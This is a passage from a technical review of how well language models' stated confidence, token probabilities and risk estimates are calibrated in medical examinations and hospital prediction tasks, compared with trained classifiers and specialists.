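| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 90% / 72% | 0.84 | 66% / 9.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 95% / 91% | 0.70 | 66% / 37% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 55% / 52% | 0.71 | 44% / 12% |

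(The paper's abstract gives slightly different ranges, 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for letter probability.)

GPT-3.5's stated confidence was nearly useless for detecting its wrong answers, 91% of which were above even the best cut-off. The probability a model assigned to its answer letter worked much better in all nine models. The percentages above the cut-offs make both measures look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same questions they used to test them.

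The letter probability was better than stated confidence mainly at ranking answers. It also tended to be too high. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09 with the letter probability and 0.10 with stated confidence, and for some of the larger models, stated confidence had the smaller calibration error. Changing the prompt, for example by telling the model it was a medical expert, made little difference.

The method works only when the model picks a lettered option without reasoning first, and doctors seldom have a list of options that is sure to contain the right diagnosis.

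### Agreement across repeated answers

In 2024, Savage and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on three sets of open-ended cases: 418 licensing questions with the answer choices removed, 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 105 scenarios that the team had written. Physicians marked the replies. GPT-4 got only 32% of the journal cases right.

In free text, token probabilities are harder to interpret. A model that is sure of the diagnosis may still hesitate between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which lowers the probability of each word without making the diagnosis any less certain. Savage and colleagues therefore also ran every case 15 times and measured how far the answers agreed, on the assumption that a model that knows the answer will keep giving it. They measured agreement in two ways:

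- **Counting.** GPT-4 read the 15 answers, identified the most common one and counted how many matched it. If 9 of the 15 did, the confidence was 60%.
- **Similarity.** A smaller language model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an "embedding"). A formula then calculated how close the lists were to each other, with 1 for identical meaning.

Agreement generally performed better than both token probabilities and stated confidence. On diagnosis questions, AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.79 when agreement was measured by similarity and 0.66 to 0.74 when it was measured by counting. Both measures were usually weaker on treatment questions, perhaps because several treatments can be acceptable when the answer key allows only one.

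Counting was better calibrated because nearly all the similarity scores fell between 0.8 and 1. If eight answers are "pulmonary embolism" and seven are "pneumonia", counting gives 53%, but the similarity score could still be around 0.9 because both phrases name acute lung diseases. That would be far too high as a probability. The similarity score can still rank cases well, and a hospital with enough cases with known answers could work out how often answers with each score are correct. Without such cases, counting is safer.

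Savage and colleagues measured stated confidence by showing the model its own answer and asking it to rate that answer from 0 to 100. The ratings were almost always too high, but for Llama 3 they separated right diagnoses from wrong ones better than agreement did.

Agreement between repeated runs does not reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. In 2026, *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* reported that five models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, gave the same answer in all five runs to between 94.6% and 98.0% of the questions. Yet three of the five answered only about half of the clinical examination questions correctly. Because agreement was close to 100% for nearly every question, it could not identify many of the errors.

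Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared the methods on newer models. They ran each of 94 multiple-choice quiz cases with images 20 times. Their combined score multiplies the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. For example, an answer given in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% scores 48%. The table shows AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

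| Model | Confidence stated in first run | Share of runs that agree | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Agreement was clearly better only for Gemini, and 94 cases are too few to settle the smaller differences. The combined score had a lower ECE than the share of agreeing runs in all four models, falling from 0.206 to 0.098 for GPT-5. Some of that improvement is automatic, because multiplying by a number below 1 lowers the result, which helps any overconfident model. Han and colleagues also devised the score on these cases. Repetition is slow too, as one GPT-5 run took about 71 seconds on average and 20 took about 29 minutes.

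### High ratings on dangerous errors

An average can hide what happens with the worst mistakes. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4, which date from 2024 and 2025, answered each question twice, once with details such as the patient's age and insurance and once without. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers.

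In one case, Grok correctly replied that the report did not confirm a rib fracture. When the prompt also included the patient's age, 87, Grok instead gave advice on how such a fracture heals. Gemini graded the second reply as a clinically significant error. Grok rated its confidence at 8 or more in all 7 of its clinically significant errors, GPT-4o mini in 106 of 113, and Claude in 16 of 26.

These proportions are high because nearly every answer had a high rating. The paper's error rates imply that about 99% of GPT-4o mini's answers were rated 8 or more, so most of its errors were bound to be among them. Of the answers rated 8 or more, 16.1% were wrong or incomplete, the same share as among all its answers, so a high rating gave a patient no extra reason to trust the reply.

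Claude's lower proportion might mean that it detected some of its worst errors, but the counts are inconsistent. The paper's table lists 16 such errors for Claude, not 26, and 131 for the three models together, not 146. The grades are also doubtful. Radiologists reviewed a tenth of the answers and agreed with only 3 of the 17 that Gemini had graded as clinically significant errors. They found two more such errors in answers that Gemini had graded as accurate.

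### Newer models

Calibration on examinations has improved. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) used the two-step prompt of Savage and colleagues on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, both from 2025, compared with 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. The six-model average ECE ranged from 0.041 in dermatology to 0.141 in social and preventive medicine.

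Greater accuracy could account for much of this. GPT-5 got 91.1% of the questions right, so if it had stated 91% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been almost zero over the whole set. Boie and colleagues did not report an AUROC, which would have shown whether the models were less confident when they were wrong.

Other tests of GPT-5 gave conflicting results on how well its confidence tracks its accuracy. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.92 for its confidence on a small benchmark of 135 trials. On the ultrasound cases of Han and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.72. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (2026) found no significant correlation between its confidence and its accuracy. A result from one set of questions evidently does not carry over to another,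 let alone to patients.

Overconfidence persists in open-weight models. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four of them on Spain's examination for specialist training. Their mean confidence was between 91% and 99%, and their accuracy was between 62% and 76%. The gap was no larger on the 2025 examination, which the models could not have seen in training. Leaving the least confident answers blank did not raise their scores under the examination's marking scheme.

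A model can also be underconfident. GPT-5.5 answered all 135 trials of the small benchmark correctly, but its mean confidence was only 79%. Its AUROC could not be calculated because it had no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

The strongest models now answer nearly all standard examination questions correctly. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested models in October 2026 on 1,273 licensing questions. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.9% correctly, which leaves only 40 wrong answers from which to judge its confidence. The researchers did not ask it or the other text-generating models how confident they were. They did examine the confidence of 13 "decision models", a new type that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text.

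The probabilities of these decision models separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. But among answers with a probability of at least 90%, 1.7% were wrong for the model JEV and 12.8% for Solar Decide Flash. A hospital that accepted all such answers without review would have a very different error rate depending on which model it used.

### Converting confidence into a risk

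*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on X-rays of children's wrists. Each model answered Yes or No to whether there was a fracture and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The paper converted this confidence into a risk of fracture, subtracting it from 100% when the answer was No. The resulting risks had AUROCs of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

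Gemini gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, so the confidence added almost no information to its Yes or No answers. GPT-4o gave mostly high numbers with Yes and mostly low numbers with No, so it may have been stating the chance of a fracture instead of its confidence in the answer. If so, "No, 10" meant a 10% risk, and subtracting it from 100 turned it into 90%. Asking directly for the probability of a fracture avoids this ambiguity, but the number still has to be checked against whether patients actually had fractures.

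## Hospital records and questionnaires: stated risks against trained classifiers

Hospital records include what happened to each patient, so researchers can use them to score a language model's stated risks directly. They can also use the records to train a classifier for comparison, which is a conventional statistical or machine-learning model fitted to past patients with known outcomes. These comparisons usually use XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. XGBoost is trained on hundreds or thousands of local outcomes, whereas a language model is normally given none.

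### Three diagnoses in 660 patients

Gao and colleagues gave the records of their 660 inpatients to two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. Physicians who read the charts judged that 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% had an abnormal heart rhythm (arrhythmia) and 11% had heart failure. A template turned each record into one sentence listing the patient's age, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, temperature, alertness and 18 blood measurements.

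The researchers obtained probabilities from each model in three ways. They used the percentage it wrote, they used its token probabilities for Yes and No, and they trained XGBoost on its embedding of the record, a numerical version of the text. As a baseline, they trained XGBoost on the original measurements.

The written percentages had a mean AUROC of 0.509 and the token probabilities 0.499, so neither was better than guessing. The embeddings did much better, and for sepsis, XGBoost trained on them ranked patients almost as well as XGBoost trained on the measurements. The conversion to text had evidently preserved the useful information, but a classifier had to be trained on known outcomes to turn it into a useful prediction.

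The table shows the expected calibration errors, with the base rate of each condition in brackets.

| Source of the probability | Sepsis (43%) | Arrhythmia (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on measurements | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral, written percentage | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Llama3, written percentage | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, token probability | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
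| Llama3, token probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

An error of 0.77 is near the maximum. If Llama3's percentages for heart failure were all too high, they averaged 88% in a group where 11% had the condition. The template may have contributed to the error, since it described every patient as "getting worse". Even a good physician would have struggled to recognise an arrhythmia from the inputs, which included no heart rate or ECG, but XGBoost had the same inputs.

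When the researchers added each patient's sex to the sentence, Llama3's error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Sex can't be that informative about heart failure. It seems more likely that the extra words switched the model from one default answer to another, which happened to be close to 11%.

### A low calibration error that ranks nobody

Gao and colleagues report that the token probabilities for sepsis always lay between 0.323 and 0.337, so they gave every patient about a one-in-three chance, whatever the chart contained. These probabilities still had a lower calibration error than XGBoost, 0.07 against 0.09, and anyone choosing a method from the sepsis calibration errors alone would pick them.

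When all the predictions fall in one group, the ECE is just the distance between that group's average and the base rate. For a constant prediction of 0.33 it would be:

- sepsis: 0.43 − 0.33 = 0.10
- arrhythmia: 0.33 − 0.16 = 0.17
- heart failure: 0.33 − 0.11 = 0.22

The published errors are all within 0.04 of these. One of the published figures must be slightly off, because with a base rate of 43%, no set of predictions in the reported range could have an error as low as 0.07. The token probabilities look well calibrated for sepsis and poorly calibrated for heart failure only because sepsis was more common. In a hospital where a third of patients had heart failure, the same probabilities would have an error close to zero.

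### Discharge and transfer to intensive care

The Brier score can mislead in a similar way. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict whether inpatients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. They also used records from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, to test whether the models could predict which emergency patients would move to intensive care within the same period. The researchers gave the models 1,500 records from each source, first alone and then with five similar cases and their outcomes in the prompt. They compared the models with CatBoost, a trained classifier similar to XGBoost.

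| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Trained classifier | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

A forecaster who says 50% for everybody has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the base rate, because every error is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. On the discharge task, GPT-4 scored about the same and GPT-3.5 scored considerably worse.

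In predicting transfers to intensive care, GPT-3.5 has a much better Brier score than GPT-4 but ranks patients slightly worse, barely above chance. Its Brier score is probably better because transfers were rare and it gave nearly everyone a low risk. If 6% of patients were transferred, a forecaster who predicted 0% every time would have a Brier score of exactly 0.06. GPT-4 must have given high risks to many patients who never went to intensive care.

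The language models fell far short of the trained classifier even with well-chosen examples, which Brown and colleagues had expected to bring them close. Five examples give little information about a base rate. With 6% of patients transferred, five patients picked at random would include no transfers 73% of the time (0.94^5).

The prompt asked for a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct, rather than the risk of the outcome. Misreading "No, 95%" as a 95% risk would have ruined the scores on a rare outcome. GPT-3.5's score of 0.060 shows that this didn't happen on the intensive care task, but a direct question about risk would have been a fairer test. GPT-4's performance also depended on details that barely affected the classifier's. Removing all demographic information lowered GPT-4's AUROC for intensive care with examples from 0.610 to 0.530, while the classifier's stayed at 0.894.

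### Why token probabilities did better on other data

Token probabilities failed in Gao's patients, but Gu and colleagues found that they had a higher AUROC than written percentages in 29 of 30 comparisons. The difference in AUROC was as large as 0.08 and tended to be greater in smaller models. The tasks may explain why the two results differ. Four of Gu's five datasets were examination questions, and the fifth asked for facts recorded in the notes of 200 patients, such as marital status and tobacco use. A model could have learned the answer in training or could find it in the notes. Gao's models had to infer a diagnosis from blood results, and if a model can't distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it, a better way of reading its probabilities won't help.

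Gu's AUROCs, mostly above 0.85, are also less impressive than they look. The researchers reduced each question to two options, A and B, and measured how well the probability of A separated the questions where A was right from those where B was. A model that always stated the same confidence in its answer would have an AUROC equal to its accuracy, provided it was equally accurate whether A or B was right. Llama-3.1-70B answered 92.7% of the US licensing questions correctly, and its written percentages had an AUROC of 0.932, so they added almost nothing to the choice of letter. Its token probabilities added more, with an AUROC of 0.963.

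Gu and colleagues also concluded that the gap widens when one answer is rare, which would matter for uncommon diseases. However, they created that imbalance by swapping the order of the options until A was right in, for example, 5% of the questions. This didn't make the questions any more like a search for a rare disease. The models gave their explanations after the number, so the experiment doesn't show how reasoning first would have affected the results.

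### Newer models rank patients better

Gao, Brown and Gu all tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their AUROCs are a poor guide to how well current models perform. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models for the risk of death in hospital, based on notes from the first 24 hours. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898, compared with 0.880 for the best of the smaller, older language models that the researchers trained for the task.

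The trained models still outperformed the language models when the input was tables of vital signs and other measurements instead of notes. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.943 for AdaCare, a specialised classifier. The tables covered the stay up to its end, so the task was closer to recognising a death than to predicting one.

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* reports similar results. Across five hospital tasks, DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.725 without task-specific training, while a far smaller language model trained on the tasks averaged 0.852. For mortality alone, their scores were almost the same, at 0.942 and 0.959, perhaps because the signs of approaching death are much the same everywhere and well covered in textbooks.

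### A depression questionnaire in 6,395 students

*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also reports calibration figures for newer models. Students at Huangshan University in China filled in several psychological questionnaires in autumn 2024. The models received each student's age, sex and scores for anxiety and other symptoms, and estimated the probability that the student had screened positive for depression, defined as a score of 53 or more on the Self-Rating Depression Scale.

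The researchers trained the classifiers on first-year students, compared all the models on second-years, and ran a final check on third-years. They tried three small, fast language models with four prompts each, with reasoning switched off, and kept the two best combinations, GPT-5.4 mini with two example students and Gemini 3 Flash with four. Half the examples in each prompt had screened positive. The table gives results for the 2,186 second-years, of whom 24.4% screened positive. The last row is calculated from that base rate.

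| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression | 0.844 | 0.174 | −1.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.818 | 0.157 | −0.95 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.834 | 0.167 | −1.21 | 1.04 |
| 24.4% for everyone | 0.500 | 0.185 | – | – |

Both language models ranked students nearly as well as XGBoost, and their Brier scores beat the constant forecast. Their calibration slopes were close to 1, so the stated risks were spread out by about the right amount. The main fault was that the stated risks were too high. Yang and colleagues fitted the intercept and slope together, so the intercept is the log-odds of a positive screen for students given a 50% risk. At that stated risk, the fitted risk was about 23% for Gemini and 28% for GPT.

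Logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, had the same error despite its local training. The researchers had fitted it with "balanced" weights, which treat the two outcomes as equally common. Since only 16% of first-years screened positive, this multiplies the odds by about five, so a student with a real risk of 16% gets 50%. The formula learned which scores mattered, but its risks did not reflect the base rate, and its Brier score was worse than those of both language models. XGBoost's risks did reflect the base rate, but the researchers had also corrected them on a separate group of first-years, an advantage the language models lacked.

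Even a base rate learned locally can go out of date. Among the third-years, 27.9% screened positive, and XGBoost's intercept rose from 0.25 to 0.46, which means it underestimated risk by more than before. Gemini's intercept improved from −1.21 to −0.93, probably only because positive screens had become more common. The third-years are also a fairer test of ranking, since the researchers had chosen the two language models by their results on the second-years. Among the third-years, the AUROCs were 0.808 for GPT, 0.820 for Gemini and 0.835 for XGBoost.

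The prompt had a large effect on how high the stated risks were. With the plainest prompt and no examples, Gemini ranked students well (AUROC 0.814), but its Brier score of 0.294 was far worse than that of the constant forecast. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ECE of the twelve combinations (0.061) but also the lowest AUROC (0.624). Choosing by calibration error would therefore have selected the model that was worst at identifying students who screened positive.

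A fixed cut-off can also make a language model look better than it is. If the university had followed up every third-year student with a predicted risk of at least 50%, then for every 1,000 students GPT would have found 183 of the 280 who screened positive, with 129 false alarms. XGBoost would have found only 74, with 17 false alarms. But 50% is an odd cut-off when a quarter of students screen positive. At a cut-off of 17.4%, which the researchers chose using data from first-year students, XGBoost found 245, but with 303 false alarms. GPT was also inconsistent across ten runs on the same record, giving risks on both sides of 50% for 23.6% of students, compared with 1.5% for Gemini.

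The outcome limits what the results mean for patients, because a positive screen is a questionnaire score and no clinician examined the students for depression. The inputs also overlap with the outcome, since anxiety scores had a correlation of 0.60 with depression scores. In practice, no one would use 126 questions to predict the result of a 20-question form. One strength of the design as a test of probabilities is that every student had a recorded outcome that required no judgement, which Gao's chart reviews could not offer. The experiment can show whether a model turns a set of scores into the right percentage, but not whether it can estimate the risk of depressive illness. The models also returned "evidence" for each number, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether it explained the number.

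### What local outcomes teach a classifier

Logistic regression shows most plainly what a classifier gets from local data. It calculates the risk from a sum:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b₁ × (first variable) + b₂ × (second variable) + …

Fitting means choosing the values of a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Without special weighting, this sets the constant a so that the average predicted risk equals the observed rate in the training patients. The classifier therefore gets the base rate from its training data, while a language model reading one chart has to estimate it unless the prompt supplies it.

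Each b is the weight of a variable in this hospital, given the other variables. *MedJev* (2026), a test of a newer type of model, describes local training as capturing relationships specific to the population and outcome. In the Vanderbilt data, for example, the inputs were demographic details and 15 features from the log of who had opened which parts of the patient's record. Some patterns of clicks probably precede a discharge at Vanderbilt, but no textbook describes them. The researchers also entered −1 wherever a number was missing. A classifier can learn what a missing value implies, for instance that nobody thought a test necessary, whereas a language model may take −1 for an impossible measurement.

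In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant to rank 18 findings in patients with a brain haemorrhage by importance. It consistently ranked the motor score of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which records how a patient moves in response to speech or pain, among the more important findings. The motor score counted for very little in an XGBoost classifier trained on local patients. This doesn't mean the score is medically unimportant, because the eye-opening score, which XGBoost relied on heavily, may already have supplied most of the same information.

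This could explain why the language models nearly matched XGBoost on the student questionnaires but fell far behind it on the Vanderbilt discharges. A high anxiety score means much the same in Huangshan as in the published literature, so the models mainly lacked the base rate. For the click logs, they also lacked the predictors' weights. The student experiment also used much newer models, which may account for some of the difference.

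Trained classifiers do not always outperform language models. In paediatric diabetes, the Cedar system did better than they did. Classifiers also need enough outcomes to learn from. When Zhu and colleagues trained AdaCare on ten cases instead of the full set, its AUROC for death fell from 0.943 to 0.800, below the 0.860 that GPT-4o reached with its best prompt. Yet among Covid-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China, ten cases were enough for CatBoost to reach 0.994. A hospital needs less local data when its measurements strongly separate the patients who die from those who survive.

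## Brain haemorrhage and stroke: recent models against specialists and risk scores

A classifier fitted to local patients is hard for a language model to beat, but many hospitals don't have one for the outcome they need to predict. After a brain haemorrhage, the forecast more often comes from a specialist, who sometimes uses a score that adds up a few findings from the examination and the scan. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) compared a recent language model with both specialists and a risk score in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*.

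The study's patients were in intensive care in Antalya, Türkiye, after an aneurysm had burst and bled around the brain. Between about day 3 and day 14 after such a bleed, some patients lose the blood supply to part of the brain. This complication, delayed cerebral ischaemia, is hard to notice in sedated patients. In the study, 45% of patients who developed it died in intensive care, compared with 15% of the others.

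In May 2026 the researchers gave the records to GPT-5.5 Thinking through the ordinary ChatGPT website. It judged each patient three times, using data from day 1, then days 1 and 3, then days 1, 3 and 5, in a new chat each time. The prompt asked for a risk category (low, moderate or high), a percentage, a confidence in that percentage, and a rating of how far each of five groups of findings supported the prediction. Two specialists with 14 and 16 years in intensive care judged the same data, but chose one of four ranges (0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% or 76–100%) instead of giving a percentage. Three other doctors decided who had developed the complication. They found it in 60 patients, ruled it out in 141 and could not decide about 15, which left 201 for the main analysis.

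| Data available | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | AUROC, specialist 1 | AUROC, specialist 2 | GPT-5.5 intercept | GPT-5.5 slope | GPT-5.5 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.712 | −0.04 | 0.81 | 0.187 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.709 | 0.728 | 0.725 | −0.24 | 0.90 | 0.189 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.738 | −0.35 | 0.97 | 0.183 |

For a model with no local training, this is good calibration. The worst intercept, −0.35, means that the stated odds should be multiplied by 0.71, so a stated risk of 35% should have been about 28%. This intercept implies an average stated risk of roughly 36% on day 5, whereas 30% of the patients had the complication. The slopes are uncertain because there were only 60 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the first one runs from 0.44 to 1.18.

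A constant forecast of 30% would have had a Brier score of about 0.209 (0.30 × 0.70), so GPT-5.5 improved on it by only 10 to 13%. Its percentages were about right on average but, like everyone else's, didn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients very well. SEBES, a score for brain swelling on the first CT scan, had an AUROC of 0.716 by itself, slightly above GPT-5.5's on day 1 and not significantly below it on day 5.

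GPT-5.5's AUROC rose from 0.703 to 0.747, probably because the later records partly described the complication it was supposed to predict, rather than because it used the later data well. By day 5, 16 of the 60 patients already had documented signs of the complication. A fall in the Glasgow Coma Scale, for instance, was both an input and one of the criteria for the diagnosis. When Ay and colleagues left out these 16 patients, the three AUROCs were 0.706, 0.700 and 0.710, so four more days of measurements made no detectable difference.

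### What "non-inferior" means

Ay and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 was non-inferior to both specialists. A non-inferiority test checks whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than a tolerable margin, here 0.10 in AUROC. On day 1, the model's AUROC was 0.021 lower than the first specialist's (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.064 to +0.022). The lower end of the interval is above −0.10, so the model passed. It passed all six comparisons, one with each specialist at each of the three time points.

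How much this means depends on the margin. The specialists' AUROCs averaged about 0.73, against 0.50 for guessing. With a margin of 0.10, a model could therefore pass even if it lost more than a third of the specialists' advantage over guessing. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a study of artificial intelligence in breast screening, used a margin of 0.05. With that margin, GPT-5.5 would have passed only one of the six comparisons, the one against the second specialist on day 5.

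A wide margin is easier to defend when the new method benefits patients in another way. *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI* also allowed a margin of 0.10, for a prostate scan that is quicker than the standard one and needs no contrast injection. Ay and colleagues justify theirs by saying that the model would assist clinicians, not replace them. A poor estimate would then do less harm, but a doctor who already has a specialist's estimate gains little from another that may be worse.

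The answer format gave GPT-5.5 an advantage too. Specialists had to choose one of four ranges, so two patients they would have put at 30% and 45% were tied in the 26–50% range, whereas GPT-5.5 could give each patient a different percentage. To remove this advantage, the researchers sorted GPT-5.5's percentages into the same four ranges and recalculated the AUROCs.

| Data available | GPT-5.5 AUROC in four ranges | Difference from specialist 1 (95% interval) | Difference from specialist 2 (95% interval) |
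|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.666 | −0.058 (−0.109 to −0.012) | −0.046 (−0.105 to 0.010) |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.688 | −0.040 (−0.098 to 0.013) | −0.036 (−0.098 to 0.023) |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.724 | −0.040 (−0.086 to 0.012) | −0.014 (−0.069 to 0.041) |

On day 1, non-inferiority no longer held against either specialist. GPT-5.5 ranked patients significantly worse than the first specialist, with the whole interval below zero. With day 3 added, GPT-5.5 passed the non-inferiority test by 0.002. The original analysis compares a model that could give any percentage with specialists who could not, and the specialists might have ranked patients better with the same freedom. The analysis isn't wrong, though, because finer numbers help a doctor who has to rank patients.

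The average of two specialists' estimates had an AUROC of 0.741 on day 1 and 0.773 on day 5, higher than either specialist's alone or GPT-5.5's.

### Fewer missed patients and more false alarms

GPT-5.5 did best on false reassurance, the researchers' term for putting a patient who later developed the complication in the low-risk category. Over the three time points, it did this 12 times out of a possible 180, compared with 25 for the first specialist and 36 for the second.

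GPT-5.5 gave 13 to 24 fewer false reassurances than the specialists because it rated fewer patients low-risk. Among patients who never developed the complication, it gave a low rating 30.5% of the time, compared with about 53% for the specialists. Over the three time points, that is about 95 more judgements in which one of these patients didn't get a low rating.

That trade-off might be worthwhile, since the complication is dangerous and treatable and a warning leads to closer monitoring or another scan. But either specialist could have made much the same trade-off by calling fewer patients low-risk. The AUROCs provide no evidence that the model was better at distinguishing patients who developed the complication from those who did not.

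### How confident is the model in the 30%?

The third item in each reply was GPT-5.5's confidence in its own risk estimate. This differs from confidence in a Yes or No answer, which can be converted into a risk. For example, two patients might each have a stated risk of 30%. The first has a complete record, so more information is unlikely to change the estimate much. The second has no usable scan, so the estimate is much less secure and a scan might change it to 10% or 60%.

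Statisticians usually express uncertainty about a risk as an interval, such as 20% to 45%. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* recommends reporting such intervals with risk formulas, because many formulas are based on too few patients and give unstable predictions for individuals. A reply of "30%, with 74% confidence" is vaguer because it doesn't give the range to which the 74% applies.

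About a quarter of GPT-5.5's predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong. Even accurate risk estimates can produce this error rate. If 100 patients each have a 25% risk of a complication, predicting no complication for all of them would be wrong for about 25. Making that prediction for all 201 patients here would have been wrong 30% of the time.

Other results are more damaging. Average confidence was about 74 when the prediction turned out right and 73 when it turned out wrong, so a doctor could learn almost nothing from it. The number was also unstable. The researchers ran 20 patients three times at each time point and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated runs match perfectly. It was 0.968 for the risk, which moved by only 3.9 percentage points on average, but 0.527 for the confidence. (Part of that gap arises because confidence varied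 so little between patients that small fluctuations counted for more.)

The design would have allowed a better test of GPT-5.5's confidence. If the confidence was informative, the day 1 estimates with the lowest confidence should have changed the most once the data for days 3 and 5 were added.

### Similar risks, different reasons

The fourth item was a short, structured rationale. GPT-5.5 and the specialists each rated five groups of findings: neurological severity, the scan, inflammation, unstable circulation and disturbed metabolism. For each group they chose "supports", "no notable contribution" or "inconsistent with the prediction".

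The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the overall risk category, kappa between GPT-5.5 and the specialists ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. For the five groups of findings, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.36 with the first specialist and from −0.01 to 0.23 with the second. The model and the doctors often reached a similar risk but attributed it to different findings.

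The two specialists also agreed poorly with each other on these ratings, so the model's poor agreement with them doesn't show that it reasons differently from a doctor. The three options may be too crude. If a patient's sodium is slightly low, one doctor may tick "supports" and another "no notable contribution" without disagreeing about anything important.

GPT-5.5's agreement with itself across repeated runs is more informative. Kappa was 0.85 for inflammation but only 0.50 for unstable circulation. The model changed its answer on whether circulation mattered while giving nearly the same risk percentage. Perhaps circulation had so little effect on the percentage that either answer was defensible. But a doctor who saw one reply would have taken the circulation rating as part of the reason for the risk, and the next reply might have left it out.

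### Risks of death that are too high

In the study where GPT-5.3 Instant ranked findings differently from XGBoost, Kuo and colleagues also asked the model for each patient's risk of death in hospital. The 435 patients were in intensive care in Taiwan with bleeding inside the brain, and 86 (19.7%) died. GPT-5.3 had an AUROC of 0.861 to 0.874, depending on the prompt, and XGBoost had 0.913.

For each method, the researchers looked for the cut-off that best separated deaths from survivals, meaning the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of survivors correctly placed below the cut-off). It was 0.16 for XGBoost and between 0.74 and 0.88 for GPT-5.3. A little algebra shows why the second range is suspicious. Suppose a proportion π of N patients die, and consider moving one patient with a true risk r from the low-risk group to the high-risk group. On average:

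- sensitivity rises by r / (Nπ)
- specificity falls by (1 − r) / (N(1 − π))

The gain is larger than the loss whenever r is greater than π, so if a model's risks are correct, its best cut-off should lie near the base rate. XGBoost's best cut-off of 16% is close to the base rate of 19.7%, and GPT-5.5's best cut-offs in Antalya, 32% to 35%, are close to the base rate of 30%. Chance can shift the best cut-off in small samples, but it is unlikely to shift it from 20% to 86%.

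Kuo and colleagues did no formal calibration analysis and warn against treating the cut-offs as direct evidence of miscalibration. Their sensitivities and specificities can be converted into numbers of patients, however, and these are direct evidence. With the plainest prompt, they come to:

| Stated risk of death | Patients | Died | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 198 | 3 | 1.5% |
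| 50–85% | 88 | 18 | 20% |
| 86% or more | 149 | 65 | 44% |

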